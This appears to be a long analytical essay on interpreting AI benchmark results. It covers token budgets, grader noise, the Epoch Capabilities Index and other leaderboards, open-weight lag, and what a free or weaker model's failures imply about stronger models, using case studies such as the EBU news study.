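The HealthBench result needs some caution because an older, smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, did the marking, and its marks were noisy. Compared with two stronger models, it marked 17% of submissions too high by more than 0.2 out of 1, and was too low about as often. The researchers argue that such errors cancel out on average. But the test keeps the best of several attempts, and the highest of ten noisy marks is more likely to be too high than too low, so some of the 28-point gain may come from marking errors. This problem hardly affects Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-4o-mini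 wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers.

Even with perfect marking, the usefulness of ten attempts depends on the method for choosing among them. On METR's RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, agents could see their own scores as they worked, so a program could keep the best attempt. According to *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, the results never quite levelled off as METR's staff added attempts, although the staff had expected them to. A single attempt usually did level off if it went on long enough.

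### Why newer models gain more

A higher score can mean that a model solves harder tasks, that it solves the same tasks more often, or that it needs fewer tokens to solve them within the budget. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately:

- Reach is the share of tasks that the model solves in at least two independent runs, which excludes most lucky successes.
- Reliability is how often the model succeeds on the tasks within its reach.
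- Efficiency is how many output tokens it needs to solve them.

Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks that had enough tasks to analyze. The newest model's estimated chance of having a FrontierMath problem of average difficulty within reach was 63 percentage points higher than the oldest model's, but the difference on SWE-Bench Pro was under 4 points. Reliability improved everywhere except on HealthBench. Efficiency improved less consistently. The newest model needed about 75% fewer output tokens than the oldest on the Cyber CTFs and 20% fewer on SWE-Bench Pro, but showed no clear reduction on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

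A small token budget can therefore hide much of the difference between an old model and a new one. If the new model is better mainly at hard tasks that take millions of tokens, both models will fail them under a tight limit and get similar scores. On the Cyber CTFs, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, newer models scored higher and gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens.

Tillman (2026) suggests a reason in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*. During training, a model learns to reason with a limited amount of computing per task. Early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 seem to have improved with extra computing up to roughly that amount and then stopped. Some recent models keep improving far beyond it, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. He thinks companies only began to master this in the past year, perhaps only in some domains. Outsiders cannot easily check, because companies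 do not publish how much computing they used per task in training.

Results from October 2026 show a similar pattern for models newer than those in AISI's paper. FrontierML, a benchmark from Induction Labs, gives agents 12 hours and $10, $50 or $200 to spend on machine-learning projects. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.4, 52.4 and 58.8 at the three levels. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro rose from 25.5 with $10 to 29.6 with $200, so its gap to Opus grew from 20 points to 29, and its highest score was well below Opus's lowest. The agents spent the money on computing and data for the projects, which is different from giving a model more tokens to think with.

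### Two hours or fourteen

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI estimates this for its Cyber CTFs at an 80% success rate. The best models' horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million.

The limit matters so much because longer tasks need more tokens. For 78 of its own tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve the task with the time it takes a skilled person. The relationship roughly follows a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures seem to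 imply a steeper rise than the power law does, so both are best taken as rough.

A fixed token limit doesn't affect short tasks but cuts off the longest ones first. The Last Ones, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, was not completed by any model with a budget below 30 million tokens. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, so each further gain of that size took twice as many additional tokens as the last. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that some frontier evaluations now require hundreds of millions of tokens.

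The token budget also affects how fast progress appears. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because the extra tokens raised the newest models' horizons most. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives a doubling time of 40–50 days with the larger budget and 67–91 days with the smaller one. AISI's earlier and better-known estimate of 4.7 months also used 2.5 million tokens but covered models since late 2024, so the difference between 4.7 months and 40–50 days reflects newer models as well as a larger budget.

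The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. In May 2026, the longest task in the suite took experts 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Unless AISI has added longer tasks since, a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task it tested. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time even with the small budget, and the sixth every time without a limit. AISI wrote then that it kept the 2.5-million-token limit partly because success rates without one were too high to calculate a horizon. Its later estimate uses a statistical method that allows for the token limit, but the method can't make up for a lack of longer tasks.

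### Bigger tasks cost more anyway

Newer models may look better partly because they use more tokens, either because they take on longer tasks or because they cost more relative to a person doing the same task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues for keeping these separate. A person also costs more for a day's work than for an hour's, so if an AI system takes on a task ten times as long and uses ten times as many tokens, its cost as a share of the human cost stays the same. Redwood reserves "inference scaling" for gains that come from raising that share, which cannot continue indefinitely if the AI is to remain cheaper than a person.

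Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the sustainable kind, but it illustrates the argument with invented data. AISI's costs give the claim some support. In its study with Irregular, runs limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, an expert would cost $1,200 for a 12-hour task, so even the most expensive run would cost less than 5% as much. The comparison leaves out the cost of failed runs and of the staff who set up the test. It is also a poor guide to very short tasks, where an agent that keeps searching for the answer could easily cost more than a person.

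### Token limits are not subscription plans

People sometimes read AISI's two token budgets as a comparison of free and paid AI. *Get You a Model*, a post that urges readers to buy a subscription, cites AISI's work to argue that people on a free plan get "maybe a tenth of the improvement". It treats the 2.5-million-token results as those of a cheap tier and the 50-million-token results as those of an expensive one.

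AISI gave the same frontier models the same tools and changed only how long they could work. Free users often have a smaller model and fewer tools as well as less computing, but AISI did not compare plans, so its figures don't measure the effect of the model or tools. AISI's "small" budget of 2.5 million tokens is large for a chat. The post estimates that a good answer of several paragraphs takes about 1,200 tokens, so this budget would cover the text of roughly 2,000 such answers. The post also describes 50 million tokens as 37 million words of inner monologue, but an agent uses much of its budget to reread its own history.

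To measure what free users lose, a test would have to give the same tasks to the free and paid versions of a product, each with the models, tools and limits its users get.

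## Which model counts as the state of the art?

To measure how far a free or older model falls short, a tester has to compare it with the strongest model, which keeps changing. Between February and June 2026, four new models in turn took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale of general ability, according to Epoch AI's table of releases. The model that leads in mathematics may trail in software, and a company's best model may be unavailable to anyone outside it. A claim about "the best model" should therefore specify the date, the field and whether models unavailable to the public count.

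### How the ECI combines many benchmarks

Single benchmarks don't work well over long periods. Strong models all score near 100% on an easy one, weak models all score near zero on a hard one, and few models have taken the same set of tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, deals with this by placing models and benchmarks on one numerical scale. The approach resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

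expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing values that fit all the scores. If models that do well elsewhere do badly on one benchmark, its estimated difficulty goes up. The scores are the only data, so a model's maker, release date and training compute have no effect on its ECI.

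Scores determine only relative positions. Adding 10 to every *C* and every *D* would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would stretching the scale and reducing the slopes to match. Epoch therefore sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, just as the Celsius scale fixes the freezing and boiling points of water.

The index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch first rescales the scores so that random guessing earns zero, and it corrects for known errors in the tests. For 14 benchmarks, it relies on developers' self-reported scores. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may publish only their best results. Epoch reduces this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish bad results as well as good ones.

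### Reading a gap between two models

Epoch AI puts GPT-5.6 Luna, ChatGPT's free model in August 2026, at 156.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the Plus model, at 161.1. The table below uses the formula to turn that 4.9-point gap into expected scores. WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) are real benchmarks, with difficulties and slopes estimated by Epoch. The third benchmark is invented.

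| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 145.4 | 0.08 | 70% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI | 145.4 | 0.21 | 91% | 96% |
| Invented, harder benchmark | 159 | 0.21 | 36% | 61% |

The paid model's 4.9-point lead produces a difference of 25 percentage points on the harder benchmark, but someone who tested only on ARC-AGI might conclude that the free model was almost as good. With a slope of 0.21, the lead multiplies the odds of success by about 2.8 at any difficulty, which barely changes the scores once both models are close to 100%.

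The leading ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so the 4.9-point gap is about four months of progress. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon that METR measures.

Each ECI value has a 90% interval. Luna's runs from 153.8 to 158.6 and Sol's from 158.7 to 164.4, so Sol is very probably stronger, though by an uncertain amount. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 162.5 and 161.7, are much harder to rank because their intervals overlap almost completely.

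A model's ECI reflects its best results, because Epoch AI takes the highest score on each benchmark across thinking levels and providers. For example, its records list Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking off and at several higher settings, all under a single ECI. Luna's ECI of 156 may therefore be well above the level of a quick answer in the free app. Versions with similar names can also differ a lot. GPT-5.5 Instant came out 12 days after GPT-5.5 but scores 143.6, while GPT-5.5 scores 158.7, a gap larger than a year's progress at the frontier.

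ECI values also change when Epoch adds new results, because Epoch re-estimates the whole scale. Lee gave Fable 5.1 a score of 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By 23 October, its score was 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A comparison should take both models' values from the same edition of the index.

### Arena ratings and the Artificial Analysis index

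On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess. A model with a 70-point lead over another has about a 60% chance of winning a vote between them. The formula has the same form as the ECI's, with an opposing model in place of a benchmark. Voters may reward tone and layout as well as accuracy, and few can check a long proof.

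Artificial Analysis combines results from a set of hard benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. The set changes over time, so scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1 in June 2026. Its successor, Fable 5.1, later scored 53, presumably because the firm had moved to harder tests.

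*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of published studies, uses the ECI as its main scale and Arena and the Artificial Analysis index as checks. Arena is the more independent check because Epoch leaves chess-style ratings, such as Arena's, out of the ECI. The Artificial Analysis index shares some benchmarks with the ECI, including Humanity's Last Exam, so agreement between them is less informative.

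The three scales can rank two leading models differently, as they did with GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. The marketing-software company Improvado reports that the two tied on the Artificial Analysis index and that Astra led on the ECI. Fable came first on Arena's board for agents, but its lead was within the margin of error.

### Strengths that a single score averages away

It is hard to name the best model for software engineering, even on a given date. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the best to date. Lee reports that in Epoch's scores for individual fields, Astra led in mathematics with 170 but trailed Fable 5.1 in software, 164 to 167. In coding-agent tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra matched Fable 5.1 and cost about 40% less per task. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) still judged it bad at software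 engineering in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

Sometimes a cheaper model leads. On the tax test in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, an attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the marking criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5, from Anthropic's middle tier, passed 10.8% of the time, compared with 9.6% for Fable 5.1 and 4.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The difference between the two Claude models is small enough to be chance, but anyone who used a general index to pick one model for tax work would probably have left Sonnet out.

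Epoch AI points out that a specialist model may have a low ECI despite being excellent in its own field. It may also have no ECI because it has too few scores.

Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which raises the scores more than the underlying ability. Epoch sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. The Chinese company Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks when it announced its open-weight model Kimi K3. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). On the ECI, however, it is level with Opus 4.8 and almost 4 points behind Sol. Moonshot may have trained for those benchmarks or chosen ones that suited its model. Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers have targeted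 mathematics. Models from the same company differed 186-fold in how efficiently they turned training compute into results on a mathematics test, compared with 41-fold on a general test.

Being first on an index doesn't mean that a model can do a particular job. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, and the leaders met about 65% of the marking criteria, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report. A later round included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of the ECI. Neither met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

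### Four frontiers

The answer also depends on who can use the model.

- **Open-weight:** Anyone can download the model and run it on their own hardware. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, are among the strongest.
- **Public:** Anyone can use the model through a company's service, though often only by paying. In early December 2026 the leaders were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's strongest public models belong to its Gemini 4 family.
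- **Restricted:** Only approved users get access. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, alongside Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards. It offered Mythos only through trusted-access programs for cybersecurity and life-sciences work, as *Claude Fable and Mythos trim the verbiage* reports.
- **Unreleased:** The model is still inside the company that built it.

A model can move between these groups suddenly. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not tell foreign users from American ones in real time, according to *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second*. While Fable 5 was offline, GPT-5.5 Pro was again the highest-scoring public model.

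Safeguards can also change which model answers. Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* describes how Anthropic blocked some requests to Fable 5 or sent them to Opus 4.8. Users couldn't see these interventions until Anthropic apologized for its original design and made them visible. A tester who doesn't check for such substitutions may record Opus's answers as Fable's.

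### How far behind are open-weight models?

The usual way to measure the delay is to count the months between an open-weight model's release and that of the first closed model to reach the same score. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026 with an ECI of 157.3. The first closed model above that level was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind. By July, however, the best public model was Fable 5, a closed model with an ECI of 162.5, about 5 points above Kimi K3.

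Epoch's latest general estimate, from May 2026, is that open-weight models have lagged behind frontier models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since that January. In October 2025, it estimated the lag at three months and 7 points. Estimates of the lag in single fields are often longer. The table includes figures from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and from AISI.

| Source | Field | What it covers | Delay in months |
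|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability (ECI) | Leading models, January–May 2026 | 4 |
| yaroslavvb | General ability (Artificial Analysis) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photos | Results to September 2026 | About 7 |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 |

AISI's figure is an improvement on the 6 to 10 months it had measured for earlier open-weight models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and found it significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that the delay looks longer on some tests that use less public benchmarks, and cites a CAISI estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Developers may have trained for the well-known benchmarks,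 which would explain the difference, but the tests also cover different fields.

On some tasks, though, open-weight models beat recent closed ones. On Artificial Analysis's test of business workflows, GLM-5.3 scored 62% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60%.

As of December 2026, the best available figures are about four months for general ability and six to seven months for cybersecurity. The general-ability figure is half a year old and doesn't cover Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

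### What outsiders know about unreleased models

Public rankings reveal little about unreleased models. Epoch AI's records list an unreleased Google DeepMind system called AI co-mathematician, but give it no ECI. System cards, which describe a model's tests and risks, are another source, but companies usually publish them when they release the model. The scores in them may also be on a private scale. Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Too few results connect the internal and public data for Anthropic's scores to be directly comparable with Epoch's, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the institute by Hugo Bowne-Anderson.

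Some outside evaluators get access to models before release. Epoch AI and METR tested Claude Mythos Preview before it was released, and Epoch AI's records include pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. In April 2026, these two models showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen in its testing, so anyone who knew only the earlier public models would have underestimated what AI could already do. Early access lets outside evaluators independently assess models close to release, but they still learn little about models in training.

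Mathematicians can check a published proof without access to the model that produced it. A correct proof establishes that the model succeeded at least once. But companies choose which results to announce and rarely list the problems the model failed to solve, so published successes don't show how reliable it is.

### Choosing the comparison set

The wording of a claim determines which models a tester has to include.

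| Claim | Models to test |
|---|---|
| Free ChatGPT gets this wrong | Whatever free ChatGPT provides on that date |
| People can do this with a model on their own hardware | Leading open-weight models that fit the hardware |
| No AI that a law firm can buy does this well | Leading public models for legal work, including paid ones |
| Approved security researchers have no AI that can do this | Leading public and restricted models for cybersecurity |
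| AI cannot do this | Leading models in all four groups |

Outsiders can't run the last of these tests, so they should narrow the claim to the public models they tried and give the date.

Within a group, the tester should start with the model that leads in the relevant field, then add any whose interval overlaps the leader's. The tester should also include the top model on any benchmark that closely resembles the task, even if that model's general score is lower. For tax work in the autumn of 2026, that would have meant testing Claude Sonnet 5.5 alongside Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. If the field has no scores, the tester can choose the first candidates from a general index, and should include the best model from each leading company in case their strengths differ.

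## What can a weaker model's result show about a stronger one?

A weaker model's success supports a claim about AI in general much better than its failure does. One real success, even from a free chatbot, is enough to show that AI can do a task, because only one system has to be able to do it. The claim that AI cannot do the task is true only if every system fails, and one model's failure is weak evidence about the rest.

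### From one failure to "AI cannot"

Anyone who argues "this model failed, so AI cannot do it" needs two further premises. The first is that the model failed because of a real limit in its abilities, and not because of bad luck, a confusing prompt or a budget that ran out. The second is that no available system does better.

Repeating the test supports the first premise, but less than people might expect. After ten failures in a row, a model's true success rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), and after thirty it could still be almost 10%. If every run used the same prompt and settings, a better prompt might still have worked.

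No number of repeats supports the second premise. In AISI's runs of The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress before it had used its 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think it had probably reached the limit of its ability, so it was fair to conclude that Sonnet 4.5 could not complete the attack. But a version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from seven months later, was the first to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish.

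A writer who cannot test every system can argue that they all share the cause of the failure. For example, a model without a search tool cannot report yesterday's news, however capable it is. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a less obvious shared weakness. The study asked six models from four companies about events that the BBC had just reported, and all six did worst in Hindi, with an average accuracy of 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. A likely cause is that the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet when they answered Hindi questions. This supports a general claim far better than one chatbot's mistake would, although another model with better Hindi sources might not have the problem.

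### Is the success real?

The argument "this model succeeded, so AI can do it" assumes only that the success was real. Luck, leaked answers or hidden human help can make that assumption false.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of getting the right answer by luck on each run. Over five runs, it has a 23% chance of at least one success but only a 2% chance of two or more. McFadyen and colleagues therefore counted a model as capable of a task only after two successful runs.

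Multiple-choice questions make it much easier to get an answer right by luck. When Suzgun and colleagues turned off web search, models still picked the right answer out of five for 51–61% of questions about news from after their training ended. They apparently worked out many answers from background knowledge and the wording of the options. In a separate check on one day's questions, the researchers removed the options, and accuracy fell by 16–17% on average.

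A model may also have seen the test questions and answers in its training data, so it could be remembering the solution. Questions about fresh news largely avoid this problem, but a model that writes the questions can have a different advantage. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions for this study and came first with 95.6%, just ahead of Grok 4 with 95.0%. The researchers warn against reading much into such a small lead.

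Human help is harder to spot because people often leave it out when they describe a success. Someone might ask the same question six times and show only the best answer, or point out an error the model would have missed. If the user had to know the answer already to recognize the good attempt, the model did only part of the work. Software can sometimes choose the best attempt instead. In a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues, a language model that chose among several attempts recovered much of the gap between the best answer and the first or last one on some benchmarks.

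Even a real success shows only that the system can do the task sometimes. People who hear "AI can do this" may conclude that they can rely on AI to do it, but that depends on the success rate, which takes many more runs to measure.

### An example with 100 tasks

Suppose a tester gives the same 100 tasks to a weak model and a strong one. The weak model solves 40. The strong one solves 75, including 36 of those 40.

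| | Strong model solves | Strong model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model solves | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Weak model fails | 39 | 21 | 60 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Someone who tested only the weak model and concluded that AI can't do the 60 tasks it failed would be wrong about at least 39 of them (65%). The weak model's 40 successes do show that AI can do those tasks, including the four that the strong model fails, because the weak model is an AI system too.

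The weak model's failures help somewhat in predicting the strong model's. The strong model fails 25% of all 100 tasks, 35% of those the weak model failed, and only 10% of those the weak model solved. So the strong model is somewhat more likely to fail a task that the weak model failed, but it will still probably solve it.

How much a weaker model's failure shows about a stronger model depends on how much their results differ. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the weaker model solved 40 and the stronger one solved 42, with 38 in common. The stronger model would then have solved only 4 of the 60 tasks the weaker one failed, so a failure by the weaker model would be good evidence that the stronger one would fail too. A third model might do better than both.

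Total scores don't show which tasks both models solved. With scores of 40 and 75, both could have solved anywhere from 15 to 40 of the same tasks, so the strong model could solve between 35 and 60 of the weak model's 60 failures, which is more than half in every case. With scores of 40 and 45, it could solve anywhere from 5 to 45 of them, and a reader would need the result for each task.

Chance also affects the 39. A tester who reruns only the 60 failed tasks has selected those on which the weak model may have been unlucky, so it would probably solve a few on a second try. If it solved 6, the fair comparison would be 39 against 6. A tester who gives the failed tasks to a stronger model should therefore give them to the weak one again too.

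### Stronger on average, weaker on some tasks

It is realistic that only the weak model solves four of the tasks in the example. In work it described as forthcoming, AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks. That figure isn't directly comparable with the four tasks, because a model can do worse on a task by succeeding less often without failing it completely.

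Some of the declines could also be due to chance. If two models each have a 50% chance of solving a task and each tries it five times, the newer one will get the lower score 38% of the time. But chance probably doesn't explain all of the declines, since developers often trade one strength for another when they retrain a model. A company that replaces an old model with a better one should therefore retest the tasks the old one could do.

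A smaller model can beat a larger one in the same way. On the news questions, Gemini 3 Flash did better than the larger Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 93.7%. Flash wrote the questions, which may have helped it. But Suzgun and colleagues traced over 70% of all errors to retrieval failures, in which the system found the wrong source or none. Once a model had the right source, it almost always answered correctly, so a larger model had little room to do better.

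Which model counts as stronger can even depend on the harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) separates the effects of the model, the task and the harness on agents' scores. It then estimates how reliable a ranking is on a scale from 0 (all noise) to 1 (perfectly consistent). Rankings of fixed pairs of model and harness scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of models, which have to stay consistent across harnesses, scored between 0.148 and 0.841. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by only about 0.10. If a tester runs one model in a good harness and another in a poor one, the result may show which combination is better but not which model is.

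### When a free or older model is the right choice

For some research questions, testing the best available model would be a mistake.

A weaker model's result can show what most people get when they use AI. Only about 3% of US households were paying for AI in February 2026, according to Bank of America Institute figures in Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026). The figure leaves out subscriptions that employers and universities pay for. OpenAI had about 50 million subscribers, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, expected subscribers to always be a minority of its users. A study of how chatbots affect schoolchildren's homework should therefore test the free versions, unless the school pays for something better.

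Consumer safety is another. If a free chatbot tells someone to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, it doesn't help them that the paid version would have given the right dose. One real failure is enough to show that a product sometimes gives dangerous advice, but showing that it is safe takes a wide search that finds none. A safety tester should still count how often the failure happens, because a product with hundreds of millions of users will eventually make almost every kind of mistake.

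Claims about access depend on price. Someone who argues that free AI tutors will help poor students catch up cannot support that claim with results from a $200-a-month plan. A free version that teaches fractions badly counts against the claim, even if a frontier model teaches them well.

Researchers may also need a model that stays the same. A company can change or withdraw the model behind a product, but anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model and rerun an experiment on it years later. With the weights, researchers can also study the model's internals, which they usually can't do with a closed model. An older model is also useful as a baseline for measuring whether AI has improved. In all these cases, the conclusion applies to the model tested, and extending it to other models requires a separate argument.

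### Free assistants and the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, chose free assistants because it and the BBC wanted to reproduce the default experience, which they thought was probably the most common. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), they also argued that people should get accurate news whether or not they pay.

Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, using default settings. The questions came from what audiences had searched for, such as "Who is the Pope?" Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, and how well they separated opinion and editorial comment from fact. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers.

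The sample suited the question well, but the test differed from ordinary use in two ways. Each prompt asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, which few people do. Many broadcasters also normally try to block AI companies from reading their sites, but lifted those blocks for the test. This should have made the answers better than those the public usually got.

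The EBU described its results more broadly than its sample justified. The headline of its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), continues "45% of the time – regardless of language or territory", and the EBU wrote in the text that the finding holds whichever "AI platform is tested". The press release does not mention that the EBU tested only free versions. On its web page for the report, the EBU went from "AI assistants" to AI in general, writing that "AI routinely misrepresents news content".

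"Misrepresent" is also too strong for the 45% figure, which includes answers whose main fault was a missing source or too little context. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers. Gemini also raised the average, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The average for the other three assistants was about 34%. Still, every assistant had significant issues in at least 30% of its answers, so the broadcasters had good grounds to warn the public about these products.

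The full report is much more careful. It lists the versions tested and acknowledges that free models were less developed than paid ones. An accurate headline could have been "Free AI assistants gave answers with significant problems to 45% of news questions in mid-2025."

A change of tier can complicate a comparison over time, as it did with the BBC's own results. The share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in the new study, but the first round used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones. That change probably made the improvement look smaller. The second round also probably had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants, and this would have made the improvement look larger. The broadcasters sensibly treat the comparison as a rough indication of direction.

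Later models do better on at least some news questions. In February 2026, four of the six models that Suzgun and colleagues tested scored above 90%, while GPT-5 scored 85.0% and the older, smaller GPT-4o mini scored 69.0%. These scores can't be compared with the EBU's 45%, because choosing one of five answers is much easier than writing an answer that satisfies a journalist. But when the researchers added a false detail to the question, newer models that had scored 88–96% dropped to 19–70%. So part of the broadcasters' concern holds for stronger models too, but it took a separate test to show that.

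### Was free AI a year behind?

The argument over free models reached a wide audience in February 2026, when Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, published an essay about how quickly AI was improving. The essay first appeared on his blog on 9 February, according to Fast Company's *AI is still both more and less amazing than we think*, and reactions ranged from alarm to disbelief. In the version Fortune published, *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) wrote that the free version was "over a year behind what paying users have access to" and compared judging AI by free ChatGPT to judging smartphones by a flip phone.

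Fast Company's *In defense of not paying for AI* (2026) called the claim "provably false" and argued that people could learn a lot about the state of AI without a subscription.

Fast Company was right about ChatGPT if "behind" refers to release dates. Shumer named GPT-5.2 as the best model in ChatGPT, but that family had come out only two months earlier, and free users also had access to it. Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Free Users to Cheaper Default AI Model* reports that their default had been GPT-5.2 Instant since 11 December and that they could manually switch to the stronger Thinking version. But Gizmodo's *OpenAI defaults free users to cheapest model to cut back on costs* suggests they had to do this on every visit, so many probably never did.

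If "behind" refers to ability, Shumer has a better case. On Epoch AI's index, the Instant version of the later GPT-5.5 trailed the main version by just over a year of frontier progress. If the gap was similar for GPT-5.2, a free user who kept the default model was about a year behind, and one who switched to Thinking was much closer. Shumer warned that the apps often default to a faster, weaker model even for people who pay, so part of the gap came from the settings.

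The free plan later lost access to the stronger reasoning models. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* explains that by August 2026, the "Think" button on free ChatGPT only made GPT-5.6 Luna reason for longer. Luna was better than the previous free default, as OpenAI pointed out when it objected to the article's original wording, but free users no longer had access to one of the best models.

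How much a free model's results can show about a paid model depends on the task. In OpenAI's own evaluation on finance, medicine and law questions, Luna gave about 62% fewer answers with at least one factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant, and the paid Sol gave about 68% fewer. Someone who checked Luna's facts on questions like these would get a fairly good idea of how accurate Sol is. But they would learn much less about what Sol can do in an hour of work on a large code base. Shumer based his essay on that kind of work, describing how he told an AI what to build, left for four hours and came back to finished software.

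### "You used the wrong model"

Fast Company also objected that enthusiasts can dismiss any bad experience with AI by calling the free version obsolete. Shumer's essay illustrates the problem. He wrote that anyone who still thought AI was hitting a wall either had not used the current models, had an incentive to play down the progress, or was relying on experience from 2024. He did not allow for an honest person who had used the best model that week and found it disappointing.

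Blaming the choice of model is only the first of many possible excuses for a failure. If the best model fails too, a defender can ask whether thinking was on and whether the model had the right tools, a good enough prompt and a large enough budget, and can then say that the next model will succeed. If the defender can excuse every failure this way, the (original) claim makes no prediction.

But each of these excuses is sometimes correct. A thinking setting or a better prompt turned wrong answers to the car-wash question into right ones, and models showed abilities with larger budgets that they had not shown with smaller ones. Never accepting the setup as an explanation would therefore lead to false conclusions about what AI cannot do.

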